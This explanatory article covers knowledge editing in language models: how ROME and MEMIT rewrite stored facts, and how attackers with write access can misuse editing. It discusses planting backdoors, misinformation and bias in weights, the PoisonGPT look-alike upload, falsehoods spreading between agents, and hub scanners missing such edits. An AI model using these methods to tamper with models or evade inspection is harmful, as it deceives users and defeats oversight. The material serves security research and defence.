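# Model editing and adversarial attacks on language models: how edits to stored facts and behaviours are exploited, detected and reversed

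## How a fact is rewritten in a language model's weights

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing a chosen fact or behaviour of a trained language model while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It began as a way to maintain models, because the text they learn from stops at some date and its facts become outdated. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still rate Theresa May as more likely than Boris Johnson to be the British prime minister. Retraining the whole model to correct one name would be excessive, so an editing method changes only a small part of it, often from a single example and within a few seconds.

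The same procedure can replace an outdated fact with a current one or a correct fact with a false one. With some adaptation, it can also add a behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers. Some researchers use editing to make models safer. Others see it as a security threat, though some think edits are too shallow, and too damaging to the rest of the model, to add much to existing attacks. The disagreement is partly about how small an edit is and what else it disturbs, both of which depend on how the edit works inside the network.

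### Weights, layers and hidden states

A language model takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The calculation operates on vectors, which are lists of numbers, and uses fixed numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the model then uses the same ones for every question from every user. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used as a test bed in much early editing work, has 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 6 billion. Most of the weights are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one vector into another by multiplication.

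The calculation runs through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J. Each token enters as a vector, and each layer adds something to it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, and in GPT-2 XL it has 1,600 entries. The model computes hidden states afresh for each input and then discards them, but it keeps the same weights from one input to the next.

Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part, often called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's hidden state, so a late layer receives the sum of everything that came before. The model computes its prediction from the final hidden state of the last token.

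Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model of this kind continues with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't name the city, so the information must come from the weights.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights, and until 2020 their job was obscure. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they act as a lookup table. A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple function between them. The first matrix compares the incoming hidden state with several thousand patterns, one per row, and produces a score for each. The function in the middle sets negative scores to zero. The second matrix holds one output vector per pattern, and the layer returns the sum of those vectors, each multiplied by its score:

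FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the hidden state, K the matrix of patterns, V the matrix of output vectors and f the function applied between the two matrices. When an input matches a pattern, the layer returns the output vector stored for that pattern.

To test the idea, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 patterns from a model trained on Wikipedia text. The model had 16 layers with 4,096 patterns each. For each sampled pattern, they retrieved the 25 highest-scoring training passages and asked graduate students to find what the passages had in common. The students found at least one recognisable similarity for every pattern. One pattern in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows.

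The evidence for the output vectors is weaker. In the upper layers, the word that an output vector scored highest matched the actual next word of the passage that most strongly activated its paired pattern in about 3.5% of cases, which is far above chance but still low. In the lower ten layers, the agreement was close to zero. An ordinary input also activates between 10% and 50% of the patterns in a layer at once. In at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any individual memory, so a prediction such as "Seattle" usually can't be traced to a single memory.

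Editing methods avoid this problem by treating the whole second matrix, W, as the memory. Its input is the full vector of pattern scores, and its output is the vector that the layer adds to the hidden state. Any matrix can store pairs of vectors, each an input k and a wanted output v, if W is chosen to make Wk close to v for all the pairs together. This idea, called a linear associative memory, dates from 1972. In the editing literature, the *key* is the full vector of scores, which represents a subject such as the Space Needle inside the layer, and the *value* is the vector that the layer returns for it. (Geva and colleagues used "key" for a single row of the first matrix.) A key is usually four times as long as the hidden state, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries and the hidden state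 has 1,600, so W has about 10 million weights, or 0.7% of the model.

### Causal tracing

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Like other locate-and-edit methods, it first identifies the weights thought to hold a fact and then rewrites them directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test a theory about where models store facts, and cautioned that it was not meant for practical large-scale use.

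Researchers locate a fact with causal tracing, which uses three runs of the model on one prompt. In the first, they run the model normally and save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which obscures the subject and makes the correct answer less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the saved hidden state at one token and one layer. If the probability of the correct answer recovers, that state carried information that mattered for the answer. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the model carries this information.

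Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points. The importance of this early site was the new finding. States near the end of the network, just before the prediction, also mattered, which was expected because the answer has to pass through them.

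Meng and colleagues then asked which part of the layer was responsible. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward layer had almost no effect, so they restored runs of ten neighbouring layers. At the subject's last token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for the feed-forward parts and only 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add its stored properties to the hidden state, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact. This goes beyond what the tracing supports, because the effect appeared only when ten layers were restored together. The editing experiment was the way to test it.

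The pattern also has exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is the first one, "Windows". The layer that tracing identifies is also not always the best one to edit, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote. That paper applies ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

### The rank-one update

Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME edits a single layer, number 18 in GPT-2 XL, in three steps.

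ROME computes a key, k*, the vector that stands for "Space Needle" inside that layer. It runs the name through the model and records the vector of pattern scores at the name's last token. Because the words before the name affect the result, ROME repeats this with different short random passages before the name and averages the vectors. The paper's main text gives the number of passages as 50, but its implementation notes give 20. Leaving the passages out lowered the overall score from 89.2 to 86.1.

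ROME next finds the value v*, the layer output that would make the model answer "Paris". No formula gives v*, so ROME uses gradient descent to adjust a replacement for the layer's output until "Paris" becomes the likely continuation. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit changes where the model places the building but not what kind of thing it says the building is. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights.

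*The insertion.* What remains is to find a new matrix W' that returns v* for k* and otherwise behaves as much like W as possible. Let the columns of K now be the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, and V the values that it returns for them. ROME assumes that training has left W as the best least-squares fit between the two, which means that

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The new matrix should fit the old pairs as closely as it can, subject to the exact condition W'k* = v*. This is a standard constrained problem. Its solution satisfies

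W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + L(k*)ᵀ,

where L is a vector of unknown multipliers. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (W' − W)C = L(k*)ᵀ, and therefore

W' = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Putting this back into the condition W'k* = v* fixes the multipliers:

L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one update, hence the name. The column, L, is proportional to the gap between the layer's old output and the desired one. The row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, determines which inputs the change affects. The update shifts the layer's output for any other key k by L times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, so the output stays the same when that number is zero.

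C is the covariance of ordinary keys, computed without subtracting the mean. It measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in key space. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the edit, because C⁻¹ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator.

A two-dimensional example is small enough to work by hand. Let W be the identity matrix, so the layer returns its input unchanged. Let C = diag(4, 1), so the sum of squares over ordinary keys is four times as large in the first coordinate as in the second. The subject's key is k* = (1, 1) and the desired value is v* = (3, 1).

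- The old output is Wk* = (1, 1), so the gap is v* − Wk* = (2, 0).
- C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), and its product with k* is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
- L = (2, 0) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0).
- The update is (1.6, 0) times the row (0.25, 1), which is [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]].
- The new matrix is W' = [[1.4, 1.6], [0, 1]], and W'k* = (1.4 + 1.6, 1) = (3, 1), as required.

The edit also changes the outputs for keys it did not target. The common key (1, 0) used to return (1, 0) and now returns (1.4, 0), a disturbance of 0.4. The rarer key (0, 1) used to return (0, 1) and now returns (1.6, 1), a disturbance of 1.6. The edit needed a total shift of 2 in the first output, and the formula put most of it on the direction that ordinary text uses less. If each squared disturbance is weighted by how much ordinary text uses that direction, the total damage is 4 × 0.4² + 1 × 1.6² = 3.2. An update that ignored C would split the shift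 evenly, 1 and 1, and do damage of 5. Putting the whole shift on the rare direction would do damage of 4.

A two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because ordinary keys use both dimensions. With 6,400 dimensions, there are many directions that ordinary keys hardly use, and later methods such as AlphaEdit confine the update to them. But ROME minimises the average damage over ordinary text. An edit can therefore do serious damage to a rare subject whose key resembles the edited one, while barely changing the average.

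Editing GPT-2 XL this way takes about two seconds on one workstation graphics card, and 8,000 numbers (1,600 for the column and 6,400 for the row) fully specify the change. The edit works in only one direction because ROME stores the fact under its subject. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which requires a second edit.

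### Measuring whether an edit worked

Three measures recur in the literature. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with an edit that changes the model's stored fact about Michael Jordan's sport to baseball.

- *Efficacy*: the edit works on its own prompt. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" now leads to "baseball".
- *Generalization*: it works on rephrasings, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?"
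- *Specificity*: unrelated answers stay as they were. Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson still play basketball.

Other papers use different terms for much the same properties. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, use reliability, generality and locality. Many papers also measure fluency, because a damaged model may repeat a word, as in "baseball baseball baseball".

Some test sets apply these measures more strictly than others. CounterFact, which was released with the ROME paper, contains 21,919 false statements to insert. Its headline scores count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. The older question-answering set zsRE is stricter on this point because the new answer must be the model's first choice. However, zsRE measures specificity on randomly chosen facts, which edits seldom damage. CounterFact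 measures it on neighbouring facts, such as the location of the Louvre after an edit that changes the location of the Eiffel Tower.

On 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, each applied separately, Meng and colleagues reported these success rates, in per cent:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
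| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a learned editor | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The methods differ little in efficacy. After plain fine-tuning, the model gave the new answer to rephrased prompts, but also to prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed. Limiting the size of the weight change protected the neighbours, but the model then often failed to give the new answer when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on both measures, with specificity less than three points below that of the unedited model.

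Fifteen volunteers compared generated text and found ROME's output somewhat less fluent than that of constrained fine-tuning, a difference that did not appear in the automatic scores.

### Many facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time and does not scale to many edits. On GPT-J, successive ROME edits worked for up to about 10 facts but had begun to degrade by 32. MEMIT, which most of the same researchers built to handle thousands of facts, differs from ROME in two ways.

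It drops the exact condition. With thousands of new keys in one matrix, insisting that every one return precisely its new value is awkward, so MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the gaps between wanted and current outputs, the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant, typically around 15,000, that sets the weight of old memories relative to new ones. The scale of C cancelled in ROME, but it affects the MEMIT update. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ = diag(4, 1), the MEMIT formula gives an update of about [[0.22, 0.89], [0, 0]], which has the same direction as ROME's but is smaller. The edited key returns (2.11, 1), short of the target (3, 1), and the outputs for the two bystander keys change by 0.22 and 0.89, compared with 0.4 and 1.6 under ROME.

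MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), on the reasoning that many small changes disturb a network less than one large one. For each fact, it first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer, using the same kind of search that ROME uses for v*. The six layers together must make up the difference between this target and the current hidden state. MEMIT updates layer 3 with a change meant to supply a sixth of that difference. Because this alters the hidden states in all later layers, MEMIT recomputes them before updating layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing. It repeats this process up to layer 8, which is assigned all of the remaining difference.

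Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J and measured 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity, compared with 83.5% specificity before editing. ROME, run 10,000 times, scored about 50% on all three measures. MEND left the model nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% efficacy but ruined the model's ability to write coherent text. MEMIT was slow, taking 7.4 hours for the batch, or under three seconds per fact. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) later reported about 9 hours for 10,000 edits on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model at lower numerical precision.

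*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested whether MEMIT's softer condition for memorising new facts made the difference between it and ROME, and found that it did not. The paper rewrites both methods as one objective, which is to preserve the layer's outputs for old keys while memorising the new pairs. ROME treats the memorising as an exact condition, while MEMIT minimises a squared error. (This form doesn't need ROME's assumption that training left W as a perfect fit, because it preserves whatever W returns now.) When a stabilised version of ROME and MEMIT were both confined to a single layer, there was almost no difference on single edits, with combined scores on GPT-2 XL of 89.57 and 89.51. The paper also derives EMMET, a batched version of ROME with exact conditions, which handled up to 10,000 edits about as well as MEMIT did.

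Spreading edits across several layers helps with large batches, but not on every model. When MEMIT edited a single layer, it could handle batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and only 256 in Llama-2-7B. Beyond those sizes, using several layers improved results on the two GPT models but not on Llama. Gupta and colleagues remark that GPT-J, the source of much of the early evidence, seems unusually easy to edit and is therefore not the best model for judging the field.

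### Learned editors, external memories and prompts

Fine-tuning, the baseline in all these comparisons, continues ordinary training on new text. It computes the gradient, the direction in which moving the weights makes the wanted answer more likely, and takes a series of small steps in that direction. With a single example, the model tends to overfit. It memorizes the sentence without learning the fact, or starts giving the new answer whatever the question.

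MEND, developed by Mitchell and colleagues, trains small auxiliary networks to turn the raw fine-tuning gradient into a better-targeted weight change. A weight matrix in a large model may be 10,000 by 10,000, and a network that maps 100 million numbers to 100 million others would be impractical. But for a single token, the gradient of such a matrix is always the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output, so the auxiliary networks only need to handle 20,000 numbers. Each training example contains an edit, a rephrasing of the edit and an unrelated input. The loss falls when the edited model answers the rephrasing correctly and its output on the unrelated input stays the same.

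Training the editor takes less than a day on one graphics card, even for models with more than 10 billion weights, and each edit after that is almost immediate. On GPT-J, Mitchell and colleagues reported an edit success of 0.88 (a combined measure of efficacy and generalization), against 0.80 for fine-tuning, with about a quarter of the damage to general text prediction. That looks better than MEND's 37.9% specificity in the table above, but the two evaluations used different models, training data and tests. MEND's own evaluation checked for damage on random unrelated inputs, while CounterFact checks for it on neighbours. The MEND paper contains an example of the weakness that CounterFact measures. After an edit naming Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, the model also named him as vice president.

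Two further approaches leave the original weights unchanged. External memories such as SERAC and GRACE keep new facts in a separate store and use them when a question seems related to one of them. In-context editing, of which IKE is the usual example, puts the new fact in the prompt, sometimes with examples of how to use it, and relies on the model to follow the prompt.

*Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists what each approach needs to change one fact. LoRA, in the second row, is a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The shares are approximate and vary with the model.

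| Method | Training needed first | Examples for one fact | Original weights changed | Weights added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | yes | thousands | 100% | none |
| LoRA | yes | hundreds | none | about 1% |
| MEND | yes | 1 | up to 4% | none |
| ROME | no, but must locate the layer | 1 | up to 1% | none |
| MEMIT | no, but must locate the layers | 1 | up to 3.4% | none |
| IKE (in-context) | no | 33 | none | none |

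Youssef and colleagues cite running times of just under 170 seconds for ten MEMIT edits to LLaMA-7B and less than 7 seconds for ten MEND edits, excluding the time to train MEND's editor.

The table makes fine-tuning look slightly worse than it is. People normally fine-tune on thousands of examples, but fewer can be used, and the ROME and MEND experiments both fine-tuned on a single statement. Their results were poor, but they tested only particular training recipes. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reported that a reworked fine-tuning editor kept a model's general abilities intact after 100,000 edits, while the two specialised editors it was compared with declined sharply beyond 20,000. The paper also tested the editor separately on models of 72 billion weights. Its results count against the argument that specialised editing tools give an attacker something that ordinary training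 does not.

### What an attacker with write access can do

Someone who can only type into a model can make it say false things by putting a false statement in the prompt, which is called an in-context edit. The statement has to be in the prompt every time, where it takes up space and anyone who can see the prompt can find it. The edit doesn't change the model itself, so its effect ends with the conversation and doesn't spread to other people's conversations. An attacker can reach strangers' prompts by hiding text in a web page or document, but that text also has to be in the prompt to have an effect.

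Write access is the ability to alter a model's weights before others use it. A model edited with ROME or MEMIT has the same number of weights as the original and answers at the same speed. It gives every user the new answer, and nothing in the prompt explains why.

Write access also allows an attacker to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Youssef and colleagues describe a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in the model gets approved whenever the application contains the trigger, while other applications are processed as usual. The bank's tests would not reveal the backdoor unless one of them happened to include the trigger. Someone who can only prompt the model can try to persuade it to approve a loan, but cannot set it up in advance to approve one because of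 a meaningless token.

Meng and colleagues warned in both papers that their methods could be used to insert misinformation. Anyone can download an open model, edit the copy and upload it to a public hub such as Hugging Face, perhaps under a name close to the original's and with a claim of better performance on some task. Youssef and colleagues point out that these platforms do not verify whether the training behind such a claim took place. Getting other people to use the copy is harder. This method cannot affect a model that a company hosts behind its own interface, unless the company built it on weights that somebody else had already edited.

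## The case that editing is a security threat

A position paper by Youssef and colleagues makes the fullest version of this argument, in four claims. Editing suits attackers because it is easy to obtain, takes little compute, works well and is hard to notice. Researchers have already used it for harmful ends in experiments. Model-sharing websites don't verify altered copies, and few users or regulators are looking out for them. The claims depend on each other, because editing would be a smaller threat if somebody inspected the altered models or if the edits ruined them.

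### The argument, and who is exposed

Working code for ROME, MEMIT and most other editing methods is free online. Libraries such as EasyEdit put several methods behind one interface and include worked examples, so a person with modest programming skills can edit a model by supplying a few facts. As evidence that edits work, Youssef and colleagues cite ROME's scores of 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% for generalization on GPT-2 XL with zsRE questions.

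In this argument, "stealthy" means only that an edit leaves unrelated facts and general abilities intact, so someone using the model for ordinary work notices nothing odd. A person who also has the original weights can detect the edit much more easily, because subtracting one set from the other shows which weights have changed.

To support its claim about misuse, the paper cites experiments, mostly from 2024, in which researchers used editing to plant backdoors (BadEdit is the best known), biased statements and misinformation. Editing can also weaken safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Hazra and colleagues used ROME to write an unethical response into a model, and the model then gave more unethical responses on other topics too.

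In the scenario given for the third claim, someone fine-tunes a public model on news articles, which makes it better at summarising them, and then adds an edit that favours one political view before uploading it. Anyone who tests the advertised improvement will find that it is real. To catch the edit, the platform would have to establish that the new weights come only from the training described.

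Lack of awareness of malicious editing helps the attacker. People expect language models to make mistakes, so a reader who spots a planted falsehood will probably blame a poor model rather than sabotage. The paper argues that institutions also overlook the threat. Most regulation concentrates on training and training data, it says, while companies such as Anthropic and government bodies such as the British AI Safety Institute concentrate on dangers inherent in a model, including models not yet built. The paper credits the EU's AI Act with addressing deliberate alteration.

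How exposed people are to a maliciously edited model depends on how directly they work with its weights. Companies that build models are unlikely to adopt a doctored one unless an employee is responsible, but their reputation suffers if someone redistributes an altered copy of their work. Specialists who fine-tune models for a particular field are in a similar position. People who run open models themselves, often journalists or organisations with confidential material, are more exposed because they may try an unfamiliar model in the hope of better results on their task. Youssef and colleagues consider indirect users the most vulnerable, meaning people who read an article or use a program that a model helped to write, perhaps without knowing a model was involved.

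The paper rates four groups on their vulnerability, the likelihood of an attack and its impact, and gives all four a "high" for likelihood. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than data on attacks, so they are of little use for estimating how common such attacks are.

### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated every step of such an attack, from the edit to the download. They used ROME to change one fact in GPT-J, a model published by the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real one.

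To show that a benchmark would miss the edit, Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language. The two models differed by 0.1% in accuracy. This is some evidence that the edit had not badly damaged the model, but ToxiGen has no questions about the moon landings and could hardly have revealed the false answer. Anyone who asked the obvious question would have found it immediately. The stronger argument is that a tester can't know which question to ask. Huynh and Hardouin also wrote that the model remained accurate on every prompt except the target, which one toxicity benchmark can't establish. GPT-J was also a favourable choice, since Gupta and colleagues later found it unusually easy to edit.

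The impersonation was the weaker half of the demonstration. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to its account, so the trick depended on a user mistyping the name, as Huynh and Hardouin acknowledged. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The model's page included a warning that it was not from the real EleutherAI and was for research, but didn't disclose the false fact. Huynh told Vice that most people who downloaded the model probably knew what it was.

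Huynh's company, Mithril Security, was promoting a product that would certify how a model had been trained. A Hugging Face spokeswoman called the company's framing an advertisement, but agreed that knowing where a model comes from was a key issue and that existing ways of examining models could miss critical behaviour.

### How often planted facts take hold

Planting one false fact in one model doesn't show how often such edits succeed. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They call the malicious use of editing an Editing Attack, and their dataset EditAttack.

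To build the dataset, Chen and colleagues bypassed the safety training of language models to obtain false claims. Human checkers and models such as GPT-4 confirmed that the claims were false, and GPT-4 then turned each one into a fact to insert and a set of test questions. Some claims are commonsense misinformation, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". Others, which the researchers call long-tail misinformation, use rare technical terms from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine or physics. One of these is "Osteoblasts impede myelination".

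The researchers compared ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and a simple in-context edit without examples. Besides efficacy and generalization, they measured portability, meaning whether the edit still works when the question uses another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines". The table shows efficacy as percentages, with commonsense claims before the slash and long-tail claims after it.

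| Model | ROME | Fine-tuning | In-context edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 90 / 52 | 88 / 67 | 76 / 60 |
| Mistral-v0.1-7b | 85 / 83 | 29 / 42 | 99 / 100 |
| Mistral-v0.2-7b | 73 / 58 | 35 / 16 | 95 / 88 |
| Alpaca-7b | 45 / 53 | 78 / 68 | 94 / 96 |
| Vicuna-7b | 75 / 80 | 71 / 60 | 97 / 99 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that long-tail claims are generally harder to plant than commonsense ones, but efficacy was lower for long-tail claims in only nine of the fifteen comparisons. Portability differed more clearly, with commonsense claims scoring higher every time. With ROME, it averaged about 50% for commonsense claims and 16% for long-tail ones. So a model often repeated an obscure falsehood when asked in the original wording, but seldom when the question used a different name for the same thing.

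The highest scores mostly belong to in-context edits, which require no write access and show that these models tend to accept claims in their prompts. Only the ROME and fine-tuning results bear on tampered downloads, and these vary so much between models that an attacker would have to try an edit to know whether it worked. Fine-tuning was the better attack on Alpaca and ROME was better on both Mistral models, which counts against any claim that specialised editing tools are always more dangerous.

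### One biased sentence

The same study planted stereotypes, for example that the poor performer in a mathematics class is female. The test question says that a girl and a boy joined the class and asks for the poor performer's gender, without giving enough information to tell. After a ROME edit, the five models gave the biased answer to the gender questions 88% to 96% of the time. Some had rarely given that answer before editing, such as Mistral-v0.1 at 12%, but Alpaca had already given it 76% of the time. Rewording the question made a large difference for gender, and the edited Mistral-v0.1 then gave the biased answer only 24% of the time.

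Chen and colleagues then tested whether one such sentence changed answers to questions about other groups. They used BBQ, a set of questions about people in which a stereotype suggests an answer. Their bias score is the share of answers that pick a person or group rather than "unknown" or "not enough information". The scores below are percentages for Llama3-8b after one gender-biased edit, averaged over five different sentences.

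| Questions about | Unedited | ROME | Fine-tuning | In-context edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Race | 29.6 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| Religion | 68.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 59.9 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| Disability | 78.7 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 77.6 |

Editing a single sentence about gender into the model's weights raised its race bias score by more than 20 points, but putting the sentence in the prompt did not raise the score. Race-biased sentences had an even larger effect, with fine-tuning on one of them raising the score from 29.6% to 85.2%.

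Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic loss of fairness, but at least part of it could come from how bias is scored. The edit replaces "unknown" with a definite answer, and the score counts definite answers as biased. A model that had only learned to stop saying "unknown" would therefore score worse in every category, even if its guesses favoured no group. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often the guesses followed the stereotype and how often they went against it. The edit did harm in either case, because a model should not be guessing who the better job candidate is, whichever way it guesses.

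### What general benchmarks detect

To measure stealth, Chen and colleagues ran the edited Llama3-8b on four standard tests. BoolQ and NaturalQuestions test general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and NLI tests whether the model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Scores are percentage accuracy, averaged over five edits.

| ROME edit | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
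|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.40 | 35.81 | 99.60 | 85.00 |
| Misinformation | 61.12 | 35.24 | 99.56 | 84.96 |
| Bias | 61.96 | 35.88 | 99.56 | 85.36 |
| Correction of an error | 59.92 | 35.88 | 99.44 | 84.80 |

The largest drop came from the well-meant edits, those that corrected an error. The differences are small, and these four scores would not let anyone pick out the malicious edit. (The GSM8K figures are implausibly high for a model of this size and date, so that column deserves little weight.)

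But this is a weak test of stealth, because Chen and colleagues looked for hidden damage in general knowledge and reasoning, where they had least reason to expect it. Their own fairness experiment did find damage, and an edit that raises the bias score on race by 20 points would show up in any routine fairness evaluation that used BBQ. They showed that a buyer who checks only general knowledge and reasoning scores will probably miss a single edit. They did not try to detect one by examining the model's internals.

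### From one model to other agents

Language-model agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, increasingly exchange messages, so a falsehood in one may reach others. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated groups in which an attacker controls some agents' weights but not any agent's prompts.

To carry out the attack, the researchers first trained a model to be more persuasive with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then used ROME to plant false facts, some of them offensive. According to Youssef and colleagues' summary of the results, unedited agents picked up the falsehoods, and more agents did so as the conversation went on. When agents stored their chats and consulted them later, the falsehoods continued to influence them.

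The receiving agents' weights don't change. They read the false claim in their prompts, so the spread is a series of in-context edits started by one weight edit. Withdrawing the edited model would therefore leave the false text in other agents' stored chats. The experiment can't show how much of the effect is due to editing, because persuasiveness came from a separate round of training, and an attacker able to run that training could probably have taught the falsehood in the same way.

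### From one fact to later reasoning

A planted fact is more dangerous if it also changes the model's answers to questions that depend on it. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a consistent model should answer "the Seine" when asked which river runs through the Space Needle's city. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because the answer requires joining two or more facts.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines four existing datasets to test this under malicious editing. It includes 3,000 multi-hop cases with false facts and 1,868 with facts that changed over time, along with biased and unsafe edits. The table gives percentage results for Llama3-8B-Instruct on the false facts. WISE stores edits in a separate memory, and IKE is the in-context method.

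| Method | Recalls the planted fact | Multi-hop accuracy before | Multi-hop accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 15.6 | 21.0 |
| MEMIT | 92.0 | 15.0 | 16.1 |
| IKE | 55.9 | 13.8 | 30.1 |
| WISE | 100.0 | 13.3 | 47.9 |

ROME planted the fact every time, but the model gave the answer implied by that fact in only about a fifth of cases, barely more often than before the edit. The scoring was also lenient, because the model needed to give the implied answer to only one of several rewordings. Mao and colleagues write in their abstract that malicious edits "reliably induce incorrect or unsafe reasoning", but for edits to the weights, their figures show that the model reliably recalls the planted fact and seldom reasons from it. The score doesn't show whether the model gave the true answer or another wrong one in the remaining cases, so the edits could harm its reasoning more than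 the table suggests.

ROME's multi-hop accuracy on the same model was higher, at 45.6%, when the new facts resembled real changes in the world. An attacker may therefore do better with a false claim that an office has a new holder than with one that a monument is in a different place.

Mao and colleagues report much higher figures for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, up to 70%, but they edited those models only through their prompts. The best result on DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.1% to 46.0% as the number of planted facts rose from one to 3,000. These experiments provide some evidence about whether strong models reason from false text in their prompts, but they don't show that anyone can tamper with the weights of a model behind a company's interface.

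EditRisk-Bench also repeats the finding that general test scores barely change after an edit. For the bias edits, its averages and standard deviations match those of Chen and colleagues to the second decimal, although the two papers give different scores for the unedited model. That part of the benchmark shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Its own results on side effects are less favourable to attackers. After ROME edits, the models kept their earlier answers to unrelated questions only 41% to 50% of the time, whereas after WISE edits they kept all of them. A user who asked enough ordinary questions might well notice that something was wrong with a ROME-edited model.

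### What hubs check, and whether anyone has been caught

Model hubs do inspect uploads, but their scanners look for malicious code. Attackers have uploaded plenty of it. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository imitating an OpenAI release called Privacy Filter displayed over 200,000 downloads before its removal. It contained a program that stole information from Windows computers, as HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports.

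Two months earlier, someone had uploaded a fake version of the Qwen2 language model to Hugging Face. It contained no real weights, only a small file that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that every scanner on the site had either passed the model or not yet finished checking it, and that it had been downloaded 108 times in three days. Scanners that can miss a hostile program offer little protection against an edited fact, which adds no such code and leaves weights they can't distinguish from any others.

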